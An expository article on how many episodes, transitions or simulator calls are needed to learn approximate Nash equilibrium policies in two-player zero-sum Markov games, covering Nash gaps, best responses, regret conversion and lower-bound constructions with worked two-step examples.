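# Sample complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum Markov games

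## Zero-sum Markov games and how samples are counted

A two-player zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of a contest that runs over several moves. At each move, both players see the current state of play and choose their actions simultaneously. One player gains a reward and the other loses the same amount. The state then changes depending on both actions and usually on chance. This model is the basic setting for learning against an opponent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own actions.

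The learner in that setting does not know how the state will change and has to find out by playing, which can take many games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose largest version trained on tens of millions of games over more than a month. That much play is tolerable for a simulated board game but much less so for a robot. Theorists therefore ask how much play a learner needs before it can output a pair of policies close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own policy. The answer depends on the length of the game, the number of states and the number of actions each player has.

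### The episodic game

Each episode lasts H steps and starts in the same state s₁. At step h, both players see the current state s, one of at most S states. The max-player, who tries to maximize the total reward, picks one of A actions while the min-player, who tries to minimize it, picks one of B. Both then see the chosen pair (a, b) and the reward rₕ(s, a, b), which is between 0 and 1. The environment draws the next state s′ from a probability distribution Pₕ(· | s, a, b). Bai, Jin and Yu use this setup, as do Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*.

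The subscript h on Pₕ affects the final sample count because it allows transition probabilities to differ from step to step. Samples of a state's transitions at step 3 therefore don't help a learner estimate that state's transitions at step 4. This leaves HSAB separate distributions to learn. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, there are 100,000 distributions, each over up to 100 next states.

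Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode is between 0 and H. ε is measured on the same scale, so an error of 0.1 is a much smaller fraction of the range in a hundred-step game than in a one-step game. Assuming deterministic rewards loses almost no generality. Bai and colleagues remark that their results carry over to random rewards, because the transitions are harder to learn. Assuming a fixed starting state also loses almost no generality, since an extra opening step can choose the first state at random.

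Zero-sum Markov games include several simpler models as special cases. If the min-player has only one action, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner. If there is one state and one step, it is a matrix game such as rock, paper, scissors. In a turn-based game like Go, one player at each step has only a dummy action. Bai and Jin (2020) note in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that turn-based games always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Games with simultaneous moves may not have one.

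### Policies and values

A Markov policy for the max-player, written μ, is a table with one entry for every state and step. Each entry is a probability distribution over the A actions. The min-player's policy ν is the same kind of table over B actions. (Some learning algorithms output general policies, which may also use the history of the episode.)

The table needs the step as well as the state because the best action probabilities in a state can depend on how many steps remain. A small game in Renault (2019), *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, shows this. Each player has two actions. If both choose their first action, neither earns anything and the game stays in the same state. If exactly one player chooses their first action, the max-player earns 1 now and 1 at every remaining step. If neither does, the max-player earns nothing for the rest of the game. With one step left, the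 max-player should choose each action with probability 1/2. With two steps left, the max-player should choose the first action with probability 4/7, because staying in the same state is now worth 1/2 instead of 0.

Two functions record how well a given pair of policies does. The value Vₕ(s; μ, ν) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode when play stands at s and the players follow μ and ν. The Q-value Qₕ(s, a, b; μ, ν) is the same quantity with the actions at step h held at a and b. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

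Qₕ(s, a, b; μ, ν) = rₕ(s, a, b) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′; μ, ν)], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a, b)

Vₕ(s; μ, ν) = E[Qₕ(s, a, b; μ, ν)], with a drawn from μₕ(· | s) and b from νₕ(· | s)

No rewards remain after step H, so Vₕ₊₁ is zero when h = H. Anyone who knows the game's rewards and transition probabilities can then compute the value of any pair of Markov policies exactly by working backward from step H to step 1.

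### Solving a game whose rules are known

Finding the best policies also requires the value of a matrix game. Let M be a table of payoffs to the max-player, with a row for each of the max-player's actions and a column for each of the min-player's. If the max-player draws its row from a distribution p, its expected payoff is at least min over b of Σ p(a)M(a, b), so it should choose p to maximize this lower bound. The min-player should likewise choose a distribution over columns to minimize the largest expected payoff of any row. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that the best bounds for the two players are equal, and their common value is the value of the matrix game, val(M). A linear program computes val(M) by finding the largest v for which some p gives every column an expected payoff of at least v. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*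 (1994), works this through for rock, paper, scissors, where v is 0 and p puts 1/3 on each action.

The theorem does not carry over to a longer game as it stands. It relies on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, and over several steps a player's probabilities at step 1 multiply that same player's probabilities at step 2. The way round this is backward induction, which rests on the equations of Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. In the episodic game they read

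Vₕ*(s) = val( rₕ(s, a, b) + E[Vₕ₊₁*(s′)] )

where the bracket is an A-by-B matrix with one entry per action pair, and the star marks values under equilibrium play. At the last step each state is an ordinary matrix game. Once those games have values, each state at step H − 1 becomes a matrix game too, with the value of the next state added to the immediate reward, and so on back to s₁.

Renault gives a short proof. Let v be the value of the matrix at state s. The max-player can play an optimal mixed strategy in that matrix and then play optimally in the remaining steps, which secures at least v against any opponent, including one who remembers the whole history. By the same argument, the min-player can hold the total to at most v. So v is the value of the game from s, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the state and the step.

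A two-step game shows the procedure at work. Each player has two actions. The first step pays nothing. If the players' actions match, play moves to state x, and if they differ, to state y. The second step pays according to the matrix of the state reached:

| State | Payoffs, first row | Payoffs, second row | Probabilities at equilibrium, both players | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (step 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
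| y (step 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4 |
| start (step 1) | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8 |

At x the game is symmetric, so each player mixes evenly and the value is 1/2. At y, suppose the max-player chooses the first row with probability p. The first column then yields p on average and the second yields (1 − p)/3. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4, so the value is 1/4. The max-player should therefore play the row with the small prize three times out of four. If it played the row with the big prize more often, the min-player would switch to the second column, where that row earns nothing.

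The first row of the payoff matrix at the start is 1/2 and 1/4, the two values just found. Matching is worth 1/2 because it leads to x, and not matching is worth 1/4. Both players mix evenly at equilibrium, so the game value V* is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8.

A good score against one opponent is weak evidence that a policy is good. If both players choose uniformly at random everywhere, the Bellman equations give 1/2 at x, (1 + 1/3)/4 = 1/3 at y, and 5/12 at the start. That is more than the equilibrium value of 3/8, but the max-player has not found anything better than equilibrium play. The surplus comes from the min-player's mistake at y, where it uses the second column half the time instead of three quarters of the time.

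### When the rules have to be learned

Backward induction uses Pₕ at every step h. A learner without Pₕ must use observed states and rewards to estimate Pₕ or the Q-values that depend on it.

This is easy in the two-step game because the game is deterministic. A learner who knows this can learn the whole game in eight episodes, one for each of the eight action pairs at the second step, trying all four first-step pairs along the way. Randomness makes learning slower. Suppose matching actions lead to x with some unknown probability q, and to y otherwise. The first entry of the starting matrix becomes q/2 + (1 − q)/4, or 1/4 + q/4. After n tries, the observed frequency estimates q with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), so the standard error of the entry is at most 1/(8√n). Reducing that bound to 0.01 takes roughly 160 tries, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The sample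 bounds for these games contain the factor 1/ε² for the same reason.

The other difficulty is collecting the missing data. A single learner in a Markov decision process can go wherever its own actions lead. In a game the next state depends on both players, and one of them can prevent the other from observing parts of the game. Suppose that the min-player always picks the first column in state y during training. The max-player then never observes the bottom right payoff, so it cannot distinguish the actual game, where that payoff is 1/3, from one where it is 1. If the payoff were 1, the value of y would be 1/2, the game would be worth 1/2 instead of 3/8, and the optimal mix at y would be even.

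Self-play removes the obstacle because the learner controls both players during training and can have them cooperate in exploring, even though the policies it outputs are meant for play against opponents. In a procedure described by Bai and Jin, the learner picks a target state, sets the reward to 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, and treats the two players as one agent with A × B joint actions. Any good single-agent algorithm will then learn to reach the target about as often as any pair of policies can. The learner collects data there and moves on to the next target. States that remain hard to reach matter little, because if no pair of policies reaches a state with probability above δ, errors at that state change a value by at most δH.

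However, the merged agent has AB actions, and the bound for this procedure grows with AB. One of the main questions in the theory is whether a learner can succeed with a number of samples that grows more like A + B.

An early experiment by Littman gives modest evidence that the choice of training opponent matters in practice. Littman trained policies for a toy version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid, for a million steps each, using minimax-Q, a learning rule that solves a matrix game at every update. One policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and another against a second minimax-Q learner. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The first policy won 35.0% of its completed games against its challenger and the second won 37.5%, where optimal play would have broken even. Against a hand-written opponent, they won 48.1% and 53.7%. Littman attributes the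 second policy's better results to a strong opponent keeping training in the parts of the state space that matter. The differences are small and come from one tiny game. Policies trained by ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choice and settles on fixed actions, won no games against their challengers.

### Episodes, transitions and simulator calls

Published bounds count samples in episodes, transitions or simulator calls. An episode is one complete play of H steps. A transition is a single step, so K episodes contain T = KH transitions. A simulator call draws one next state for a state, step and pair of actions that the learner chooses. This requires a generative model of the game, but the learner doesn't have to play from s₁ to reach the chosen state.

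Comparing a bound counted in episodes with one counted in single steps can create a gap that is only apparent. Liu and colleagues list a lower bound of order H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes for finding an ε-approximate equilibrium. For simulator access, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a lower bound of order H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² calls. The extra factor of H comes from the unit, since each episode contains H transitions. Counted in single steps, the two bounds are of the same order, as A + B is at most twice max(A, B). The two kinds of access still differ greatly, because a learner that plays whole episodes must reach a state before it can sample there.

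Regret bounds need a similar conversion. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the policies played were from equilibrium, and authors often state it in terms of T. Bai and Jin prove a regret of order √(H³S²ABT) for one of their algorithms. Substituting T = KH and dividing by K gives an average regret per episode of √(H⁴S²AB/K). This falls to ε once K reaches H⁴S²AB/ε², which is the episode count they report.

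The form of a bound also depends on how the reward is scaled. Renault, like many game theorists, uses the average reward per step, while the learning papers use the total. An error of ε in the total is an error of ε′ = ε/H in the average, so a bound of H³/ε² becomes H/ε′², and the same theorem looks far less sensitive to the horizon.

### What Õ and "with high probability" leave out

Most upper bounds are written with a tilde, as in Õ(H⁵SAB/ε²), which means that they omit constant and logarithmic factors. For their version of Q-learning, Bai and colleagues give the full requirement as an unspecified constant times H⁵SABι/ε² episodes, where ι = log(SABT/p) and p is the permitted probability of failure. With 100 states, 10 actions per player, a billion steps and p = 0.01, ι is about 35. These bounds are useful for comparing how algorithms scale, but not for predicting how many episodes a particular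 game will take.

The tilde is also often used more loosely, to drop terms that matter only when ε is not small. The theorem behind Bai and Jin's exploration procedure has two terms, H⁵S²AB/ε² and H⁷S⁴AB/ε, up to logarithmic factors, but their summary table gives only the first. The second is larger whenever ε exceeds 1/(H²S²). With 10 steps and 100 states, that threshold is one millionth, while the total reward can be as high as 10, so the omitted term is the larger one at any accuracy a person would plausibly ask for. Chen and colleagues make a similar but broader complaint about reinforcement learning theory, that much of the earlier work could prove sharp rates only once the sample size had passed an enormous threshold.

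The theorems allow a failure probability p because the data is random, and any algorithm may see an unrepresentative run of next states. They hold with probability at least 1 − p over all the randomness in the training run, including the learner's own choices of action, and guarantee nothing otherwise. Lowering p takes relatively few extra episodes because p appears only inside the logarithm. Going from a failure rate of one in a hundred to one in a million raises ι in the example above from about 35 to about 44, which requires roughly a quarter more episodes.

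### From Shapley to finite-sample bounds

Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley's 1953 paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* describes Shapley's model as having no fixed horizon but ending with probability 1, and then treats play that never stops. For four decades, stochastic games were studied mainly by game theorists, who assumed the rules were known. Littman brought them to machine learning in 1994 along with minimax-Q, and Hu and Wellman followed in 2003 with Nash Q-learning. The theory of that period was asymptotic. It described what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, but did not give the number of episodes needed for a particular accuracy. An exception was R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002 with a finite guarantee, but Bai and Jin point out that its notion of regret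 is too weak to yield equilibrium policies.

Finite sample bounds for approximate equilibria appeared from 2017 on, at first under strong assumptions. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, studied games that continue indefinitely and are scored by long-run average reward. They showed that a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε is enough if the opponent plays an optimistic best response. Their analysis also required that each player be able to reach every state whatever the other does. In 2019 Jia and colleagues and Sidford and colleagues obtained near-optimal sample bounds for turn-based games with a simulator. In 2020 Bai and Jin, and separately Xie and colleagues, proved bounds for learners who have to explore by playing, without a simulator or the earlier assumptions. The better of these bounds was Õ(H⁴S²AB/ε²) episodes. Later that year Bai and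 colleagues reduced the dependence on states and actions to S(A + B), but with a higher power of H.

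## What makes a pair of policies an approximate Nash equilibrium

All of these episode counts are for learning a pair of policies whose error is at most ε. The error depends on how each policy performs against its strongest possible opponent, which the learner may never have faced in training.

### Best responses

Suppose the max-player commits to a Markov policy μ. A best response is a min-player policy that makes the expected total reward as low as μ allows. Finding one is a single-player problem. In state s at step h, choosing column b brings an expected reward of Σₐ μₕ(a | s) rₕ(s, a, b), and the next state follows the same weighted average of the distributions Pₕ(· | s, a, b). Both depend only on s, h and b. The max-player has in effect become part of the environment, which leaves the min-player with an ordinary Markov decision process. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline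 Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) defines the best response through this reduction. Backward induction then solves the problem, with a minimum over columns in place of the value of a matrix game:

Vₕ(s; μ, †) = min over b of Σₐ μₕ(a | s) ( rₕ(s, a, b) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′; μ, †)] )

The dagger marks the player who best-responds. Bai and Jin give this equation and the symmetric one for Vₕ(s; †, ν), the value when the max-player best-responds to ν.

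The min-player's best response to a Markov policy doesn't need to randomise, because a single column always attains the minimum. It doesn't need memory either, because once the max-player's Markov policy is fixed, the min-player faces a Markov decision process, where how play reached a state doesn't affect what happens next.

If the max-player in the two-step game chooses each row with equal probability in every state, each column at x gives an expected reward of 1/2. At y, the first column gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/6, so the min-player's best response always plays the second column there. The states x and y are equally likely whatever the min-player does at the start, so the expected total is (1/2 + 1/6)/2 = 1/3. A uniform min-player also does badly, because a best-responding max-player always takes the first row at y, gets 1/2 there, and gets 1/2 overall.

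### The Nash gap

Let V(μ, ν) be short for the value at the starting state s₁. Then V(μ, †) is the least that μ can earn and V(†, ν) is the most that ν can concede. The game value always lies between them:

V(μ, †) ≤ V* ≤ V(†, ν)

The left half holds because the min-player's equilibrium policy keeps the value of μ at or below V*, and a best response to μ does at least as well for the min-player. The right half follows from the same argument with the players swapped. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) calls this relation weak duality.

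The Nash gap is the distance between the two ends, and it splits into a shortfall for each player:

V(†, ν) − V(μ, †) = [V(†, ν) − V*] + [V* − V(μ, †)]

The bracket containing μ is the max-player's shortfall, the amount by which its guaranteed reward falls below the game value. The bracket containing ν is the min-player's shortfall. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the gap is zero only at an exact equilibrium. Bai and colleagues call a pair an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if its gap is at most ε. When both players play uniformly in the two-step game, the max-player's shortfall is 3/8 − 1/3 = 1/24, the min-player's is 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8, and the gap is 1/6.

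The value of the game, V*, cancels out of the gap, so an algorithm can bound the gap without knowing V*, as long as it can bound each policy's value against a best response.

### What the max-player's policy guarantees alone

If the gap is at most ε, so is each shortfall. For every min-player policy ν it follows that

V(μ, ν) ≥ V(μ, †) ≥ V* − ε

This guarantee holds whether or not the opponent uses the policy that came out of training. The opponent may know μ in full, remember every earlier episode and change its play each time, so long as it doesn't see the max-player's action before choosing its own. The guarantee covers the expected total, so the max-player can still receive a low total in a single episode. Ablin and Cohen (2025) note in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* that when the game is known, dynamic programming finds an exact policy, with ε = 0, in polynomial time.

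An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, but it may not take advantage of a weak opponent. In the two-step game, the max-player's equilibrium policy earns exactly 3/8 against every opponent. If the min-player always plays the first column at y and plays uniformly elsewhere, a max-player who noticed could earn 3/4 overall by playing the first row at y. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) makes the same point with rock, paper, scissors. An opponent who plays rock for half the games and paper for the rest is easy to beat, but equilibrium play against it only breaks even on average.

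Someone who needs a policy for only one player can ignore the other player's half of the gap. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the target separately for each player. Both players update their policies by gradient steps, but the min-player takes much smaller steps, so the max-player stays close to a best response throughout. The guarantee covers only the min-player. The learner runs the method again with the roles switched to get a good policy for the max-player too.

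### Sums, maxima and starting states

Definitions of an ε-approximate equilibrium differ between papers. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, require that neither player can gain more than ε by switching to a best response while the other stays put. That gain is a different quantity from the shortfall, because its reference point is V(μ, ν), the value of the pair, where the shortfall uses V*. The gains still add up to the Nash gap, as Bai and Jin point out, since V(μ, ν) cancels just as V* did. For the uniform pair, which has value 5/12, the numbers are:

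| Measure | Max-player | Min-player | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from V* | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Gain from switching to a best response | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

By the definition in *V-Learning*, this pair is a 1/12-approximate equilibrium, yet the min-player's policy can concede 1/8 more than V*. If each player can gain at most ε by deviating, the two gains add up to a gap of at most 2ε, so each player's shortfall is also at most 2ε. A reader who takes ε as a bound on one player's shortfall can therefore be wrong by up to a factor of two. The difference is minor for sample counts, because halving ε multiplies a 1/ε² bound by four, and the Õ notation absorbs that constant.

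The choice of starting state can matter a lot. Bai and colleagues compute the gap at a single starting state, s₁. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) takes the largest gap over all states, because its games have no last step and discount later rewards, so play could start in any state. Daskalakis and colleagues average the gap over a distribution of starting states.

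Suppose the max-player plays uniformly in the two-step game and the min-player plays its equilibrium policy. Starting from y, the gap is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Starting from s₁, it is 1/24, because play reaches y only half the time. If play reached y only one time in a thousand, the gap at s₁ would drop to 1/12,000 while the worst-state gap stayed at 1/12. A learner that has to play from s₁ can't generally be expected to meet the worst-state standard, because it gets almost no data from states it almost never reaches. The standard makes sense when the learner has a simulator or already knows the game. Li assumes the game is known and proves that the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε). This result measures computation rather than sampling, so it isn't comparable to the 1/ε² bounds.

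### A correct value does not make a safe policy

In a Markov decision process, a policy that earns the optimal value is optimal. But in a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a policy can earn exactly V* against an opponent playing an equilibrium policy and still be exploitable by a different opponent.

For example, the uniform max-player in the two-step game errs only at y, where it chooses the first row half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The equilibrium min-player plays the columns at y with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Against that mix, both rows earn 1/4 (for the second row, 3/4 × 1/3), so the mistake does not lower the payoff, and the max-player earns the game value, 3/8. Against a best response it earns only 1/3. The min-player has no shortfall, so the gap of this pair is 3/8 − 1/3 = 1/24. A max-player that always chose the first row at y would also earn 3/8 against the equilibrium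 min-player, but only 1/4 against a best response.

This happens whenever the equilibrium policy mixes several rows. Each of those rows must earn the same amount against an equilibrium opponent, or the max-player would do better by dropping the weaker ones. The max-player therefore gets the same score against that opponent whatever proportions it mixes those rows in, but other opponents can lower its score if the proportions are wrong.

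Because V* depends only on the game, a learning algorithm can also estimate it accurately while playing policies that are far from equilibrium. Bai and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning produces upper and lower estimates that enclose V*, and that the average distance between them falls to ε after enough episodes. They warn that this doesn't make the policies played during learning close to equilibrium. By contrast, the distance between the estimates in Bai and Jin's algorithm is at least the Nash gap of the policies μ and ν currently in use, because in each episode the upper estimate lies above V(†, ν) and the lower one below V(μ, †).

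Accurate Q-value estimates would be enough to find an approximate equilibrium if the learner had them for every state, step and action pair. Let Q* denote the Q-values under equilibrium play, and suppose each estimate is within δ of the true one. In each state, the max-player solves the matrix game made of the estimates. The value of this game is within δ of the true value, and the max-player's mixed strategy can lose at most another δ in the true game, so the loss is at most 2δ per step. Adding up these losses from the last step to the first gives V(μ, †) ≥ V* − 2Hδ. However, a learner who explores by playing has good estimates only for the states, steps and action pairs it has tried often.

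### Policies with memory

The policies so far have been Markov, but Bai and colleagues also define general policies. Before the episode, the player draws a random number and keeps it for all H steps. At each step, its action probabilities may depend on that number and on the history so far. Liu, Wang and Jin leave out the random number, which doesn't change what a player can achieve. Because a player remembers its own earlier actions, it can draw each new action from the conditional distribution given the history, and this produces the same distribution of play against any opponent.

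General policies matter because algorithms output them. Examples include the certified policies that some algorithms assemble from their training records and the mixture at the end of this section. General policies need more care because the best response to one may itself require memory.

In a two-round game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails in each round, and the max-player earns 1 for every match. The state never changes. A max-player who flips a fresh coin each round earns an expected 1/2 per round against any opponent, or 1 in total, which is the value of the game. If the max-player instead flips one coin and shows the same side in both rounds, the expected reward in the first round is still 1/2, because the min-player can only guess. But the min-player then knows the second action and shows the opposite side. The max-player earns nothing in the second round, so this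 policy guarantees only 1/2 in total.

A Markov min-player could not do this, because in round two it sees the same state as in round one and has no access to what happened earlier. Whatever it plays, the coin-repeating policy matches it half the time and earns 1 in total. Anyone who tested that policy only against Markov opponents would conclude that it had no shortfall, when its shortfall is 1/2. In each round the policy plays heads half the time, as the safe policy does, and it differs only in repeating its first choice in round two. The definition of V(μ, †) therefore takes the minimum over all policies, with or without memory. For a Markov μ, allowing memory does not change this minimum.

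Memory also makes learning harder. Bai and colleagues show that learning a best response to an unknown general policy is as hard as a problem that cryptographers assume is intractable.

### Why averaging the tables fails

In a matrix game, the expected payoff is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. So a player who averages two mixed strategies gets the average of their payoffs. This makes averaging a standard fix for learning methods whose strategies cycle. The strategies may never converge, but their average over time approaches equilibrium.

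The value of a Markov game is not bilinear in the two policies. Let the min-player in the two-step game always choose the first column, and suppose the max-player chooses the first row with probability p at the start, u at x and w at y. Its expected reward is

pu + (1 − p)w

The first-step probability multiplies the later ones. Setting p = 1, u = 1 and w = 0 earns 1, because play goes to x and the max-player takes the prize there. Setting p = 0, u = 0 and w = 1 also earns 1, by way of y. Both policies are optimal against this opponent, but averaging their tables entry by entry makes all three probabilities 1/2 and earns only 1/2, because the max-player then takes the prize only half the time at whichever state play reaches.

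Even in a Markov game with a single state, the value may not be bilinear in the players' probabilities if the length of the game depends on their actions. Daskalakis and colleagues use von Neumann's ratio game as an example. When the players mix with probabilities x and y, let R(x, y) be the expected reward in a round and S(x, y) the probability that the game stops after it. The expected total reward V satisfies V = R + (1 − S)V, so V = R/S. Both R and S are bilinear, but their ratio in general is not. They warn that averaging over time may fail altogether unless the value is convex in the min-player's probabilities and concave in the max-player's, since the usual proof depends on this. A bilinear payoff meets that condition, but the value of a Markov game in general does not.

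### Turning regret into a policy

There is another way to average, and it does work. Let μᵏ and νᵏ be the Markov policies the learner plays in episode k. Bai and Jin define regret as the sum of their Nash gaps:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V(†, νᵏ) − V(μᵏ, †) ]

A learner with low regret has played well on average, but it still has to hand over one policy for each side. It can do so by randomising over whole policies. Before an episode, the max-player draws k uniformly from 1 to K, keeps it secret and follows μᵏ until the end. Call this general policy μ̄. Against any min-player policy ν,

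V(μ̄, ν) = (1/K) Σₖ V(μᵏ, ν) ≥ (1/K) Σₖ V(μᵏ, †)

The equality holds because the max-player sticks with its draw for the entire episode, so its expected total is the plain average over the K possible draws. No bilinearity is necessary. The inequality holds because no ν can do better against μᵏ than a best response to μᵏ. Since this is true for every ν, it is true for the best response to μ̄, and so V(μ̄, †) is at least the average on the right. The same steps for the min-player's mixture ν̄ show that V(†, ν̄) is at most the average of the V(†, νᵏ). Subtracting one from the other gives

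V(†, ν̄) − V(μ̄, †) ≤ Regret(K)/K

The mixture can be much better than the policies in it. In two rounds of matching pennies, suppose the max-player shows heads twice in odd episodes and tails twice in even ones. A best response to either policy never matches, so each secures 0. Over an even number of episodes, their mixture is the earlier coin-repeating policy, which secures 1/2 because the opponent can't tell which policy it faces until after the first round.

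Bai and Jin's version of the conversion lets the opponent respond to the policy actually drawn. The average gap over the draws then equals Regret(K)/K exactly. This lets the learner draw once, keep a single Markov policy for each side and discard the rest. Because gaps are never negative, at most half of the possible draws can have a gap of twice the average or more, but the learner may get one of them. The secret mixture avoids that risk, but the player has to store all K policies.

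Not every quantity called regret supports this argument. Bai and Jin define a weak regret, which compares the learner with the best single response to all K episodes. Weak regret divided by K equals the gap of the mixture, provided the comparison includes responses with memory. If it allowed only Markov responses, the pennies player who alternates between heads twice and tails twice would seem to have no shortfall. Bai and Jin bound weak regret only for games in which each player acts once, where memory can't help.

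Liu, Wang and Jin describe a still weaker version of regret, used in earlier work including the analysis of R-max. It sums V* − V(μᵏ, νᵏ), the difference between the game value and what the learner earned, over episodes. Low regret of this kind is useful for a learner that only has to avoid losing to its current opponent, but it isn't enough for finding an equilibrium. In the two-step game, the uniform max-player facing the equilibrium min-player earns exactly V* in expectation in every episode, so its regret by this measure stays at zero even though the pair's Nash gap is 1/24.

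## Lower bounds on the number of episodes

In the hardest games of a given size, any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. To prove a lower bound like this, theorists construct a family of games that have different best policies but are too similar to tell apart from a short record of play. Whatever the algorithm outputs after too few episodes will be wrong for some game in the family.

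### Reducing to one player

The lower bound comes from games in which only the max-player's actions affect rewards and transitions. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction, which adds a min-player with B interchangeable actions to a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. The Nash gap is then the max-player's shortfall from the optimal value, so finding an ε-approximate equilibrium means finding a policy within ε of optimal for the decision process. The game therefore requires at least as many episodes as the one-player problem.

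Swapping the players' roles gives the same bound with B in place of A. The larger of the two bounds contains max(A, B), which is at least half of A + B. Since these lower bounds ignore constant factors, the result can be written with either max(A, B) or A + B.

Bai and Jin make one player a dummy in the same way. Their bound already holds for turn-based games, so a game like Go gets no exemption. They state it as a regret of order √(H²S(A + B)T), with T counting steps, which converts to H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes. (Their summary table has H² here, one factor of H less than the conversion gives.)

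### A slightly safer action at every step

What remains is to find a one-player problem that needs H³SA/ε² episodes. Chen and colleagues attribute this bound to Chi Jin and coauthors (2018) and Domingues and coauthors (2021), but prove it in a new way, with a game built from two-state pieces. In the live state, the player has A actions and earns 1 per step. In the dead state, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Every action in the live state carries a risk of about 1/H of falling into the dead state, and at each step one action is slightly safer than the rest:

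| Action in the live state | Risk of falling | Risk when H = 10 and ε₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The best action at this step | 1/H − ε₀/H² | 0.090 |
| Action 1, when another action is best | 1/H − ε₀/(2H²) | 0.095 |
| Any other action | 1/H | 0.100 |

ε₀ determines how much the choice of action matters. Action 1 is included for a technical reason. In a reference case, action 1 is the best, with its risk still at 1/H − ε₀/(2H²), and every other action has risk 1/H. At any given step, each alternative differs from the reference case in the risk of only one action, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible.

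A wrong choice raises the probability of falling by at least ε₀/(2H²). A fall early in the episode loses a number of rewards proportional to H, so a wrong choice there reduces the expected total reward by an amount of order ε₀/H. Wrong choices at every step reduce it by an amount of order ε₀.

To find the safer action, the learner has to compare risks. After n tries of one action, the observed frequency of falls has a standard error of about √(1/(Hn)), because the variance of a rare event is close to its probability. The difference to detect is of order ε₀/H², so n has to be around H³/ε₀². In the table's example, it takes about 1,000 tries to begin to tell a risk of 9% from one of 10%. Chen and colleagues make this precise by proving that if the learner has made at most H³A/(18ε₀²) observations at a given step, any rule for picking the action there is wrong at least a third of the time, averaged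 over the A actions that could be the best one.

The player faces a separate problem of this kind at each of the H steps, but one episode can provide data on all of them. With H = 10, the chance of surviving every step is about 0.9¹⁰, or roughly a third, so many episodes test an action at every step. A two-state piece therefore takes on the order of H³A/ε₀² episodes, rather than H times as many. To build a game with S states, Chen and colleagues put S/2 independent pieces side by side and start each episode in a random one. Each episode then provides data on only one piece, so the total is on the order of H³SA/ε₀².

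Their theorem shows that regret over K episodes must be at least on the order of √(H³SAK), or HK if that is smaller. The proof also covers a policy output at the end, because it bounds the error in each episode separately and lets that episode's policy depend on the earlier data in any way. A regret bound alone would not be enough, since a learner might play badly while exploring and still output a good policy. After up to H³A/(18ε₀²) episodes in a two-state piece, the next policy has an expected shortfall of at least ε₀/192 in some game of the family. Since no policy can fall short by more than ε₀ in any of these games, a shortfall of order ε₀ must occur with at least some fixed probability. A learner that needs a smaller failure probability must play more episodes.

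### Where the factors of H come from

In the two-state pieces, the difference in the risk of a fall is as small as ε₀/H², because the total loss of ε₀ is spread over H steps and each fall can lose up to H in reward. The number of tests needed to detect this difference is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. A fall has probability about 1/H and therefore variance about 1/H, so each action needs on the order of H³/ε₀² tests. The H steps multiply the number of things to learn by H, but an episode can include up to H tests, so these factors cancel.

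They cancel only because the transitions depend on the step. If the same action were safest at every step, an episode would test the same choice repeatedly, so H³A/ε₀² tests would fit into about H²A/ε₀² episodes. The bound from this family would then drop to H²SA/ε².

A different game also gives a lower bound of order H³SA/ε². In each episode, the player makes one decision, choosing a state, a step in the first half of the episode at which to act, and an action. With probability 1/2 this leads to a state that gives reward 1 per step throughout the second half, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. For one secret combination of step, state and action, the probability is instead 1/2 + ε/H, which raises the expected reward by about ε/2. There are on the order of HSA combinations, and detecting a bias of ε/H in a coin takes about H²/ε² tosses. Each episode allows one toss, so the search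 takes on the order of HSA · H²/ε² episodes. This argument also needs transition probabilities that depend on the step. Without that dependence, the secret state and action would work at any step, leaving only SA combinations to search.

### Why AB entries might not cost AB samples

In the hard games so far, only one player's actions matter, so there is no conflict between the players. Games with conflict may require more episodes, because a general game has SAB transition distributions at each step, compared with SA or SB in the one-player versions, and a learner might have to sample them all.

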